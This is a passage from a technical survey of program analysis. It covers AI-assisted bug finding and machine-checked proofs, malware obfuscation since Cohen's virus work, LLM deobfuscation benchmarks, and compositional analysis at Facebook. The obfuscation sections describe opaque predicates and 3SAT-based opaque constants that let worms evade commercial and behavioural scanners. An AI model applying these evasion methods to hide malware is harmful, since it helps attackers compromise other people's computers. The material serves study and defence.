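Knowing the rule accounted for most of the difference, but it was a strong hint, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. The models may also have remembered some of the bugs. When asked without being shown any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model in the code-review test, found 15 of the 21 bugs without the rule. It found ten of the twelve that at least one model recalled and five of the nine that none did, so memory may have inflated its total but can't account for all of it.

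The researchers also used the models to look for bugs in the checkers themselves. Help Net Security reports several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler and more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, a static analyser that decides whether small programs may run inside the Linux kernel. In one case the Rust compiler accepted a program, written entirely in the safe part of the language, that read memory after freeing it. A proof that a set of typing rules is sound, such as Milner's for ML, does not rule out mistakes in the compiler that applies them.

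Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities on its disclosure dashboard by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid, including bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, well over half of them without outside review, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

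Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck was less impressed. He went through the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn entries and only 217 fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received, and 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities. That is 56%, far above the 30% at which Coverity's users lost patience. The sample is small and comes from one heavily tested project, so it doesn't refute the 94.2%, but it suggests that a maintainer who gets unreviewed reports may see a very different rate.

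### Machine-written proofs

Neither kind of bug finder can show that no faults remain. That requires a proof, and proofs about software used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Rocq, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). Automatic solvers were quicker but fragile. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind another proof assistant, the solver Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but when it was used for proofs about whole programs, a minor edit to the code could break the proof.

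In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Claude wrote Rocq proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Nobody could read that much, but people don't need to because Rocq checks the steps mechanically. A mistake by Claude therefore wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem, unless Rocq itself has a fault. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs for particular programs.

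The specification came from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds data to a library through an entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proof covers all of these inputs, of which fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction.

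The proofs assume that mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux match the real ones. They cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* from the news outlet РБК-Украина. Keles points out that working on compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but not the need to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. He would like people to say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". For example, an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the no-crash property.

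The file-compression library lean-zip has proofs covering compression and decompression. Testers who attacked it with an AI system and a fuzzer found two faults, both in parts that no proof covered. As *who watches the watchers* explains, one was in the code that reads archive headers, which took a file size from an untrusted header and requested that much memory without checking it. The other was in the runtime system that every program written in Lean, the library's language, depends on, and that every Lean proof assumes is correct. Similarly, a large testing project found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

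### Limits of the industrial record

Most of these successes concern properties that are easy to state and apply to almost any program, whatever its purpose, such as never crashing, writing outside an array or acquiring a lock twice. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that to check anything beyond these, someone must first write down how the application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Similarly, Claude did much better in the logic-bug test when it already had the rule.

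Tools also miss faults for years in code that nobody is trying to hide. The OSS-Fuzz libraries had been through extensive automatic testing, yet the attempt to prove them safe found old bugs. РБК-Украина mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the faults it found and proved the repaired versions safe, so for some libraries the theorem applies to the repaired code rather than the original.

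The people who use these tools generally want the faults found, or at least have no reason to hide them. Coverity's customers let it monitor their build process, which gave it access to each file and compiler setting. Driver developers can rewrite code that the verifier handles badly. Bessey and colleagues mention potential customers who planted bugs and then asked why the tool had missed them, but those customers were testing a product and said where the bugs were. The eBPF verifier has a harder job because it may have to check programs from people who want to break into the kernel, and they could exploit any of the verifier's hundred-odd bugs to do so.

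## Obfuscated code and malware since the 1980s

People who write *malware*, software meant to do harm, want checkers to fail. They can often get a copy of a checker, try their program on it, and rewrite the program until it passes.

### Cohen's virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, calls a program a virus if it infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly in altered form. Suppose that `detect(p)` always correctly reports whether `p` is a virus. Then someone can write this program:

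```
contradictory_virus():
    if detect(contradictory_virus) is "not a virus":
        infect another program
```

The program spreads, and so is a virus, exactly when the detector clears it. The detector is therefore wrong whether it clears the program or flags it, for the same reason that `halts` is wrong about `contrary`.

The proof rules out a perfect detector, but this program poses little problem for an imperfect one. A detector that flags it raises a false alarm about a program that does nothing and that legitimate users don't need.

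Some of Cohen's other examples are closer to what virus authors do. One virus inserts random, meaningless statements between its necessary ones each time it copies itself, so the copies can all look different. Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two such variants are equivalent. If such a checker existed, two variants could run it on themselves, then print different things if it reported that they were equivalent and behave identically if it didn't, so its result would be wrong either way.

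Watching what programs do doesn't fully solve the problem either, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition. Cohen suggested raising an alarm when rare events become too frequent, but noted that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

Still, every virus has some detector that catches it. Cohen describes a virus that marks infected files by putting 1234567 on the first line. A modified "run" command that refuses such files stops the virus completely, until the attacker changes the mark to 123456. Every detector also misses some virus, so much depends on whether the attacker or the defender can respond to the other. Cohen's contradictory virus calls the detector each time it runs, but an attacker can more easily check the virus against the detector once, before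 releasing it.

### Obfuscating transformations

People also hide the workings of legitimate programs. In the 1990s developers began to distribute Java programs in a form that was easy to turn back into readable source code, and some feared that competitors would copy their algorithms. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) catalogues ways to prevent this. It defines an obfuscating transformation as one that turns a program P into a program P' with the same observable behaviour. P' must finish with the same output if P finishes normally, but may do anything if P crashes or runs forever.

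They judge a transformation by three measures. *Potency* is how much harder it makes the program for a person to understand. If E measures complexity, such as the number of tests in the code, then the potency of transforming a program P into P' is E(P')/E(P) − 1, so tripling the number of tests gives a potency of 2. *Resilience* is how well the result withstands automatic tools, counting both the effort of building such a tool and the time it takes to run. *Cost* is the extra time and memory that P' needs. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) criticises how researchers have defined and interpreted potency and resilience since then, but the distinction between hindering human readers and hindering automatic tools remains useful.

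For example, adding `if (5 == 2)` to a program raises its potency, but any simple tool can remove the test. Replacing meaningful variable names with random ones is irreversible, since nothing in the program records the original names. It also doesn't slow the program. Another method translates part of the program into the instructions of an invented machine and adds an interpreter for that machine, which usually makes that part about ten times slower.

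### An always-true test

Many of the transformations depend on an *opaque predicate*, a test whose result the obfuscator knows but an analyser has trouble working out. Here is a simple one, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

```
if x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0:
    i = 3
else:
    i = -1
a[i] = 0
```

One of any two consecutive integers is even, so their product is even and the `else` branch never runs. Suppose an interval analysis starts with `x` in [0, 9]. It computes [1, 10] for `x + 1`, [0, 90] for the product and [0, 1] for the remainder. Because the remainder could be 0 or 1, the analysis keeps both branches, computes [-1, 3] for `i` and warns about a negative index.

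An analysis that records whether each number is even, odd or unknown does no better at first. If `x` is unknown, so is `x + 1`, and so is their product. But the analysis can consider even and odd values of `x` separately. The product is even if `x` is even, and also if `x` is odd, because `x + 1` is then even. The remainder is therefore always 0, so the analysis drops the `else` branch and no longer raises the false alarm.

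One example from Collberg and colleagues uses a slightly harder test, which checks whether `j*j*(j+1)*(j+1)` is divisible by 4. It always is, but splitting on even and odd is no longer enough to prove this, because an analysis that tracks only whether a number is even or odd can't tell whether an even number is divisible by 4. Splitting `j` into four cases by its remainder after division by 4 proves this. The obfuscator can then use another fact from number theory, and the designer of the analysis has to respond again.

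Code is therefore obfuscated relative to a particular analysis. Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi (2005) use this to measure potency in *Control code obfuscation by abstract interpretation*, comparing obfuscations by the coarsest analysis that can still defeat each one. In *Opaque Predicate Detection by Abstract Interpretation*, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi (2006) report that abstract interpretation greatly reduces the time needed to remove one class of opaque predicates. *LOOP* presents a tool that runs the program, turns the tests it reaches into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether they hold for every input. Tung and Harris (2020) nevertheless describe the general problem as unsolved, because opaque predicates can be constructed in so many ways.

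### Obfuscation as lost precision

Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Dalla Preda, in *Maximal incompleteness as obfuscation potency*, extend the idea beyond single tests. They treat the attacker, meaning whoever is trying to understand the code, as an abstract interpreter, and treat obfuscation as anything that makes this interpreter less precise. Their example begins with one line, `x = a * b`, and an analysis that tracks only whether numbers are negative, zero or positive. This analysis handles multiplication perfectly, since a negative number times a positive one is always negative. The obfuscated version multiplies by repeated addition:

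```
x = 1
if b <= 0:
    a = -a
    b = -b
while b != 0:
    x = a + x
    b = b - 1
x = x - 1
```

If `a` is negative and `b` is positive, the analysis adds a negative number to a positive one on the first pass through the loop, and the result could have any sign. The analysis can therefore no longer determine the sign of `x`, although both versions compute the same product.

This is the same loss of precision that makes interval analysis raise a false alarm about `x - x`. Ordinary programmers cause it occasionally and by accident, while an obfuscator can look for the operations that a given analysis handles badly and use them everywhere. The theory of Giacobazzi and colleagues indicates which information an obfuscator must destroy to defeat a chosen analysis. They also prove that two known techniques, one against disassembly and one against tools that extract the relevant parts of a program,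 cause the greatest possible loss of precision for those tools. (Whether training can do something similar to a neural network without an adversary is a separate question.)

### Three worms and five detectors

Virus scanners in 2007 mostly searched files for known sequences of bytes. Researchers had begun to build detectors that instead looked for harmful behaviour in the code, which should be harder to disguise. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda set out to defeat both kinds of detector.

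Machine code contains many constants, such as the address of the next instruction after a jump or the location of a variable in memory. Moser and colleagues hide these by replacing the instruction that loads a constant with what they call an *opaque constant*, a longer sequence of instructions that always produces the same number but is hard to predict from reading the code.

In the simple version, the program reads an arbitrary 32-bit number from memory and goes through its bits, combining a running value with one of two prepared numbers depending on whether each bit is 0 or 1. The last step overwrites every part of the value that the arbitrary number could have affected, so the result is always the same. But for an analyser that follows both branches, the number of possible values may double after each bit, up to about 4.3 billion. The analyser has to approximate, so it fails to identify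 the constant result. Moser and colleagues conceded that a defender who knows this scheme can adapt the analysis to it.

Their second version relies on a problem called *3SAT*. A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions, each requiring that at least one of three statements be true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether any choice of truth values satisfies all the conditions. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The obfuscator picks a formula that has no solution. At run time the program chooses random truth values, checks them against the formula and always finds a violated condition, usually after looking at fewer than seven. The result of the check is therefore a constant, but to predict it from the program's text, an analyser must work out that no choice of values would succeed.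 An analyser that could exactly determine every such constant could therefore solve every 3SAT problem.

Unlike the problems covered by Rice's theorem, this one is decidable, because a formula has only finitely many choices of truth values. The difficulty is the time it takes. The argument also concerns the hardest formulas, and the one in a particular program may be easy. Formulas with more than 200 conditions sometimes made programs 30 times larger, yet modern solvers usually solve random formulas of about that size in a fraction of a second, once someone has extracted them from the code. An analyst can also run the sequence a few times and see that the answer never changes. To prevent this, Moser and colleagues mix in formulas that do have a solution and let an earlier part of the program supply it. They accept that this still fails against someone who runs the program from the start.

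They tested their tool on three worms, programs that spread across networks, after confirming that every scanner detected the originals. Once the worms were obfuscated, the commercial scanners from Kaspersky and Ikarus detected none of them. McAfee and AntiVir still detected two each, because their signatures included bytes from the worms' stored data, which the tool had not altered. Changing a few of those bytes was enough to evade these scanners too.

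The fifth detector, a research tool, looked for programs that copy their own file. It searched for a call that retrieves the program's file name, followed by a call that copies the file of that name, with the name unchanged in between. It also caught none of the obfuscated worms. First, the disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, lost track of the jumps. When the researchers turned off that part of the obfuscation, the detector still couldn't tell which library functions the worm called. Even if it had known the functions, it couldn't have confirmed that both calls used the same file name.

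With the simple constants, programs grew by 237% on average and ran about 50% slower in tests with heavy computation. The extra size and slower speed matter little to a worm's author, because the worm runs on other people's computers. The tool was also fairly reliable, since only 11 of 774 Linux applications crashed after obfuscation.

Three worms are a small sample, and the designers of the five detectors had not prepared for this kind of obfuscation. Moser and colleagues said nobody had yet found their techniques in real malware. But they showed that an attacker could easily evade the detectors, including one that looked for behaviour, without changing what the worms did.

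### What cryptography allows

Cryptographers have studied whether an obfuscator can defeat every efficient analysis, including those not yet invented. Ideally, the text of an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that a person couldn't learn by running it on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs.

The main idea uses two programs. Program C returns a secret number b if its input is a secret password a, and returns 0 otherwise. Program D takes the text of another program, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only submit inputs to C and D will almost certainly never guess the password, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has the text of C can give it to D, see that D returns 1, and learn that C doesn't always return 0. Scrambling the text doesn't prevent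 this, because D only needs to run it. Barak and co-authors then combined both programs into one.

A weaker guarantee, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, is possible. It turns any two programs of the same size that compute the same function into programs that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct it from assumptions that cryptographers consider standard. If it were applied to the two versions of the absolute-value program from the discussion of interval analysis, padded to the same length, an efficient checker could no longer pass one and flag the other except by luck, even though the first was originally written more clearly.

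The known constructions are far too slow for ordinary software, so malware authors use cruder methods. These have no such guarantee, and a better analysis may defeat them.

### How defenders catch malware anyway

Program analysis can still be useful against malware. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends redefining the problem to aim for solutions that work well in practice.

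One solution is to run the program. Obfuscation has to preserve what the program does, so a disguised worm still copies its file and contacts other computers. Moser and colleagues wrote that most obfuscating transformations become ineffective once the code executes, and they concluded that malware analysis should focus on dynamic methods. But a test run shows only what the program does during that run. Malware can wait for a certain date before acting, or check whether it is being monitored and hide its harmful behavior if so.

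Signatures remain useful because attackers reuse code. Once an analyst has examined one copy of a worm, a scanner can recognise identical copies, however obscure their code is. McAfee's and AntiVir's partial success in the test came from a few bytes that the obfuscator had overlooked. Signatures don't protect the first victims, or anyone attacked with a version made for them alone.

Obfuscation can also make a program look suspicious. The code produced by Moser and colleagues contained many "return" instructions but no "call" instructions, which is very unusual. A defender could flag such files without working out what they do. However, companies also obfuscate legitimate software to protect trade secrets, so flagging obfuscated files would cause false alarms.

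How much obfuscation helps an attacker depends on what a checker does with programs it can't analyse. A virus scanner usually lets them run, so obfuscation leads to missed malware. A sound analyser raises an alarm instead, as interval analysis did on the always-true test. Obfuscation can therefore cause many false alarms, but it can't make a sound analyser approve a harmful program. The Linux eBPF verifier also rejects programs it can't prove safe, but few people would accept the same strictness for all the software on a desktop computer.

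### Language models on obfuscated code

Traditional deobfuscation tools rely on rules for particular transformations. Language models might handle a wider variety. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) tested how well models predict the output of Java programs before and after obfuscation. The transformations included renaming variables, inserting dead code and *control-flow flattening*, which cuts a program into pieces and uses a central loop to select the next piece to run. Models did consistently worse on the obfuscated programs, although these give the same outputs as the originals.

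*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested whether language models can restore the original code. The researchers obfuscated C and C++ programs, compiled them, decompiled the result into C-like text, and had the models simplify that text. They scored the output's similarity to the decompiled original by combining a neural network's comparison with the overlap in features such as function calls and return values. The decompiled text can't run, so a high score doesn't prove that the two programs behave alike.

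| Transformation | Obfuscated code, left as it was | After DeepSeek-R1 | After OpenAI o1 | After ChatDEOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False branches | 71.0% | 69.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Substituted instructions | 86.2% | 81.6% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Control-flow flattening | 68.2% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 74.0% |
| Mixed logic and arithmetic | 73.7% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Opaque predicates | 70.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% |
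| Constants built in several steps | 60.8% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

On this measure, o1 moved the code further from the original for all six transformations, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for four. ChatDEOB, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on pairs of obfuscated and clear code, brought the code closer to the original for five of the six. But its average score fell from 78.2% for single transformations to 58.3% when the researchers combined all six, below DeepSeek-R1's 62.9%. D810, a traditional tool with rules for undoing flattening, matched the original text of flattened programs better than any of the models, but it couldn't process combined transformations.

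The models were better at making code easier to read. On functions from real malware, which the researchers had obfuscated again, DeepSeek-R1 cut a standard measure of reading effort by about 60%. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), which uses 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs and 4,515 malicious ones, also found that language models simplify code more than earlier tools. Simpler code can help an analyst who is looking for clues and will check them, but it is less useful for verification, because a model can simplify a program by leaving out something important. All the models in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

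A detector only needs to decide whether a program is harmful, not restore the whole program. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a system that combines language models with decompilers and other analysis tools. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), the system reconstructs the possible paths through a program, examines the important functions and records the evidence for its verdict. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious files the system flags.

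| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The hard files were waiting for human experts because Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify them. They also appeared after the language models were trained. The system missed about three quarters of the malware among them, though some of the files may have been hard for reasons other than obfuscation. The other tools had missed any malware that it did catch.

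The precision of 0.89 also depends on the share of files that are malicious. The three figures for the hard files imply that this share was a little over half. If it were only 1 in 100 and the other rates stayed the same, then among 10,000 files the system would flag 26 of the 100 malicious ones and 396 harmless ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

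## Modular code and compositional analysis since 2009

Programmers often make code easier to analyse without trying, because they divide programs into procedures that exchange little information. An analyser can process each procedure once, record a short *summary* of what it does, and use that summary wherever the program calls the procedure. This approach is called *compositional* because it derives the result for a whole program from the results for its parts. The idea predates 2009, when researchers made it work for programs full of pointers. Facebook later ran compositional tools on more than 100 million lines of code.

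### A million paths or forty checks

Suppose a program keeps a running total, which starts at 0, and passes it through twenty procedures in sequence. Each procedure looks like this, with its own `flag` and its own fixed `amount` between 0 and 100:

```
step(total):
    if flag: return total + amount
    otherwise: return total
```

We want to show that the final total never exceeds 2,000. Each procedure has two paths, so the whole program has 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths, and an analyser that follows paths separately must check them all. This exponential growth in the number of paths is called *path explosion*.

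Alternatively, we can check each procedure separately. Each of its two paths adds between 0 and 100 to the number it receives. Checking both paths in all twenty procedures takes 40 checks, and adding up the twenty summaries shows that the final total lies between 0 and 2,000. With forty procedures, the program would have about 1.1 trillion paths, but 80 checks would be enough.

The forty checks can replace the million only if the summaries leave out nothing that matters. Each summary must cover the results of both paths, anything else the procedure may change, and what the procedure needs from its caller, such as a valid pointer. If one `step` also set the `amount` of a later one to 5,000 and its summary omitted this, the total could exceed 2,000, even though the summary would still describe the return value correctly.

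The summaries must also stay short when the analyser combines them. Twenty summaries of "adds between 0 and 100" combine into "adds between 0 and 2,000". "Adds either 0 or `amount`" is more exact, but if the amounts are different powers of two, twenty such summaries combine into 1,048,576 possible totals. If the amounts can be arbitrarily large, deciding whether the total can ever equal a given number is as hard as 3SAT in the worst case. Dividing a program into procedures therefore helps only with questions that the analyser can answer from short summaries.

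Milner's types are summaries of this kind. Once the compiler has inferred the type of `map`, it checks every call against that type without re-examining the body.

### The frame rule

Pointers make it hard to tell which memory a procedure leaves unchanged. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell, and `x ↦ 0` means that `x` points to a cell containing 0. Suppose `x ↦ 0` and `y ↦ 0`, and the program writes 2 to the cell at `x`. The cell at `y` still contains 0 if the two pointers hold different addresses, but it now contains 2 if they hold the same address. In a program with thousands of pointers, a single write might invalidate almost anything the analyser had established.

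*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, solves this with a new kind of "and". The formula `P * Q` means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q. So `x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0` implies that `x` and `y` hold different addresses.

A specification `{P} C {Q}` means that if the code C starts in memory that satisfies P, it commits no memory error, and if it finishes, Q holds. In separation logic it also means that C touches no cells except those that P describes and any that C itself creates. This justifies the *frame rule*:

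```
from     {P} C {Q}
infer    {P * F} C {Q * F}
```

The frame F can describe any other memory, as long as C does not assign to variables that appear in F. Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* applies the rule to the write above. If writing 2 to the cell at `x` turns `x ↦ 0` into `x ↦ 2`, then it also turns `y ↦ 0 * x ↦ 0` into `y ↦ 0 * x ↦ 2`.

A procedure's summary therefore needs to describe only the memory cells it uses, however much other memory the program has. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) calls the frame rule "the key to scalable reasoning" in this logic.

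### Bi-abduction on a small procedure

Someone still had to write the preconditions, which could mean studying a program for weeks before starting the tool. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2009), in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-abduction*, presented a way to infer them. Let A be what the analyser knows about memory, and let G be what the next instruction or call needs. *Bi-abduction* means finding M and F such that

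```
A * M   implies   G * F
```

M is the missing memory, which the caller will have to provide. F is the leftover memory, which the next step does not touch.

Here is a procedure that follows a pointer, where `[x]` stands for the cell at address `x`:

```
reset(x):
    y = [x]        # read an address from the cell at x
    [y] = 0        # write 0 to the cell at that address
```

The analyser starts with no memory. Line 1 needs a cell at `x` with some content Y. The missing part is `x ↦ Y`, and nothing is left over. The analyser adds `x ↦ Y` to the precondition of `reset` and continues as if it had been there from the start. After line 1, `y` equals Y.

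Line 2 needs a cell at address Y. The analyser knows only about the cell at `x`, so `Y ↦ anything` is missing and joins the precondition. Line 2 doesn't need `x ↦ Y`, so this is left over and, by the frame rule, remains true afterwards. The finished summary is:

```
before:   x ↦ Y * Y ↦ anything
after:    x ↦ Y * Y ↦ 0
```

The caller must guarantee that `x` points to a valid cell, which points to a second valid cell. `reset` then sets the second cell to 0 and changes nothing else.

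If a caller's memory is `b ↦ a * a ↦ 5 * c ↦ 7` and it calls `reset(b)`, the analyser matches `x` with `b` and Y with `a`. Nothing is missing, and `c ↦ 7` is left over, so the memory afterwards is `b ↦ a * a ↦ 0 * c ↦ 7`. The analyser can infer that the cell at `c` is unchanged without re-analysing `reset`. If a caller passes a null pointer, which points to no cell, no extra memory can satisfy the precondition, so the analyser reports a possible error. If a caller just passes on a pointer it received, the missing memory becomes part of the caller's own precondition.

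*Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) gives the general rule for running C1 and then C2:

```
{P1} C1 {Q1}      Q1 * M implies P2 * F      {P2} C2 {Q2}
---------------------------------------------------------
               {P1 * M} C1; C2 {Q2 * F}
```

The rule uses framing twice. C1 doesn't touch M, so M can move back to the start, and C2 doesn't touch F, so F still holds at the end. The condition about assigned variables applies here too, so the example uses Y, a name for the cell's original content, rather than the program variable `y`.

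The inferred precondition may be stricter than necessary. If the cell at `x` contains its own address, `reset` safely overwrites it with 0, but the precondition requires two separate cells. In the longer version of their paper, Calcagno and colleagues describe their procedure as heuristic. It returns one of many possible answers, and they chose the heuristics by looking at programs.

The analyser has to guess the precondition of a loop. For example, a procedure that frees a linked list, in which each cell points to the next, needs one cell on the first pass and another on the second, so the analyser could keep adding cells to the precondition forever. It therefore replaces a chain of two cells with a list of any length. Calcagno and colleagues justify this by noting that programs that work on lists of two or three elements rarely fail on four or five. An ordinary forward analysis then checks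 the guess and discards preconditions that don't work. Someone could easily write a program that fails only on the fifth element, but the analyser would then fail to find a proof, not produce a false one.

Earlier analyses of this kind had handled up to about 10,000 lines of code, from a narrow family of programs. The new one ran on a Linux distribution of about three million lines. It couldn't prove anything about some procedures, but failing on one didn't stop it from producing useful results for others.

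### Infer and the timing of reports

Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn founded a company to develop the method into a tool called Infer, and Facebook bought the company in 2013. Infer can find faults that span several procedures. A Facebook engineering post gives an example from DuckDuckGo's Android app. The procedure `selectFeedById` returned null if it found no matching item in a database, and the code that called it passed the result straight to a procedure that required a non-null value. Infer found the fault by comparing the two summaries.

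The saved summaries also make changes quick to check. A full analysis of OpenSSL, an encryption library of over 300,000 lines, took 22 minutes on one processor. After a small repair, Infer took 41 seconds because it could reuse the summaries for unchanged files.

The table gives figures for Infer and two other Facebook tools, mostly from *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. RacerD is part of Infer, so the fixes in the first two rows may overlap.

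| Tool | Main targets | Code | Full analysis | Problems fixed or prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | Null pointers, leaks | Tens of millions of lines | Over 4 hours for the phone apps in 2015 | Over 100,000 since 2014 |
| RacerD | Conflicts between threads | Android app, millions of lines | About 130 minutes | Over 2,500 by March 2018 |
| Zoncolan | Security and privacy faults | Over 100 million lines | Under 30 minutes | Thousands |

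At first Infer ran once a night and produced a list of faults. The team assigned 20 to 30 of them to developers, who fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms. Facebook then had Infer comment on each code change during code review, usually within about 15 minutes. The fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms.

Developers explained that a report about old code forced them to switch from their current work to an unrelated problem, which might not even be theirs. During review, they were already thinking about the code. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since the nightly list covered old faults and the review comments covered new ones, but the difference is very large. Whether people used a tool therefore depended on more than Coverity's 30% threshold for false alarms. Compositional analysis mattered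 here because a tool that had to reanalyse the whole app would have posted its comments too late for the review.

### RacerD and Zoncolan

A *thread* is a part of a program that can run at the same time as other parts. A *data race* occurs when two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Checking every order in which two threads could execute is impractical. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) calculate in *RacerD* that two threads with 40 instructions each can interleave in C(80, 40) ways, or about 10^23. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3.4 million years.

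RacerD looks for data races without exploring how the threads' steps could interleave. For each method (a procedure attached to a class of objects), it records which memory the method reads or writes, whether the method holds a lock at the time, whether it runs on the app's main thread, and whether the memory is private to one thread. It then compares these records in pairs. For example, if one method writes `mCount` while holding a lock and another reads it on a background thread without a lock, RacerD reports a race.

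Blackshear and colleagues had planned a tool that would prove the absence of races, but Facebook's Android engineers needed help sooner. The engineers were moving part of the News Feed to multiple threads, and a race could involve classes far from the code they were changing. Blackshear's team settled for RacerD, which reports likely races but may miss others, such as when the code reaches the same object by two different names or when two methods hold different locks.

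More than half of code changes took less than 12 minutes to analyse, including the time to build the code and run other tools. Developers fixed about 50% of RacerD's reports before committing the change. The rest were not all false alarms, since developers fixed only 70% of the reports from another check that in theory raises none. The team knew of only three races that RacerD had missed in production, though others may have gone unnoticed. All three were due to mistakes in the tool that the team later corrected.

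Zoncolan looks for ways that data from outsiders can reach sensitive operations. In one example, an attacker could control the `member_id` in a web form's address. By supplying `../../users/delete_user/` as the ID, the attacker could turn a request to add a group member into one that deleted the user's account. A procedure's summary can leave out the actual text and record only that an outsider who controls the argument also controls the result.

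According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs found over six months, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers reporting bugs for a reward. The team knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. These are Facebook's own figures, and they include only bugs that somebody found.

### Where the method fails in ordinary code

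Procedures often interact in ways their parameter lists do not show. If a procedure's behaviour depends on twenty global flags, which any part of the program can set, an exact summary may need a separate case for each of their 1,048,576 combinations. Shared data structures cause similar problems. Separation logic is simplest to use on lists and trees, where each cell usually has one pointer to it. In a graph with many shared cells, a change in one place can affect many others.

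Java's reflection feature lets a program build a function's name as text, which can prevent the analyser from determining which summary to use. Callbacks cause a milder form of this problem. For example, `map` calls whatever function it receives, so its safety depends on that function. In object-oriented languages, the same line can call different code depending on the object. Zoncolan accounts for every function that such a call might reach, which avoids missing faults but can cause false alarms.

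In a concurrent program, a summary that describes only the memory before and after a call may not be enough, because another thread may change the memory in between. In *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues say that Infer's guarantee holds only in a mathematical model without concurrency or method calls whose target depends on the object, although the apps they checked used both. Blackshear and colleagues leave open whether a tool as fast and convenient as RacerD could prove that a program has no races.

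Ordinary programmers use these features in moderation because they also confuse people. An obfuscator can merge unrelated procedures, pass data through global variables, and compute the target of every call at run time.

### What compositional analysis requires

Compositional analysis can work on any object, not just source code, that has identifiable parts, limited interaction between them, and summaries shorter than the parts.

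The analyser must be able to find the parts without first understanding the whole. Programmers mark the parts of their code by writing procedures, but researchers have to reverse engineer a trained network to look for its parts.

Limited interaction means that each part affects the others only through a few known channels, however complicated the part is inside. If any part can change anything in any other, a summary of one part has to describe the whole system, so dividing the system helps little.

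Whether a procedure has a short summary depends on what the analysis needs to determine. For example, suppose a procedure returns entries from a table of a million random digits. The summary "returns a number from 0 to 9" is enough to show that the result is a safe index into an array of ten elements. But a summary that predicts which digit the procedure returns for each input cannot be much shorter than the table.

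Summaries must also stay short as the analyser combines them, and clear parts and narrow interfaces do not guarantee this. In Mairson's ML program, each definition is one line long and uses only the one before it, yet the types quickly become enormous.

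## The statistical regularity of source code, from 2012

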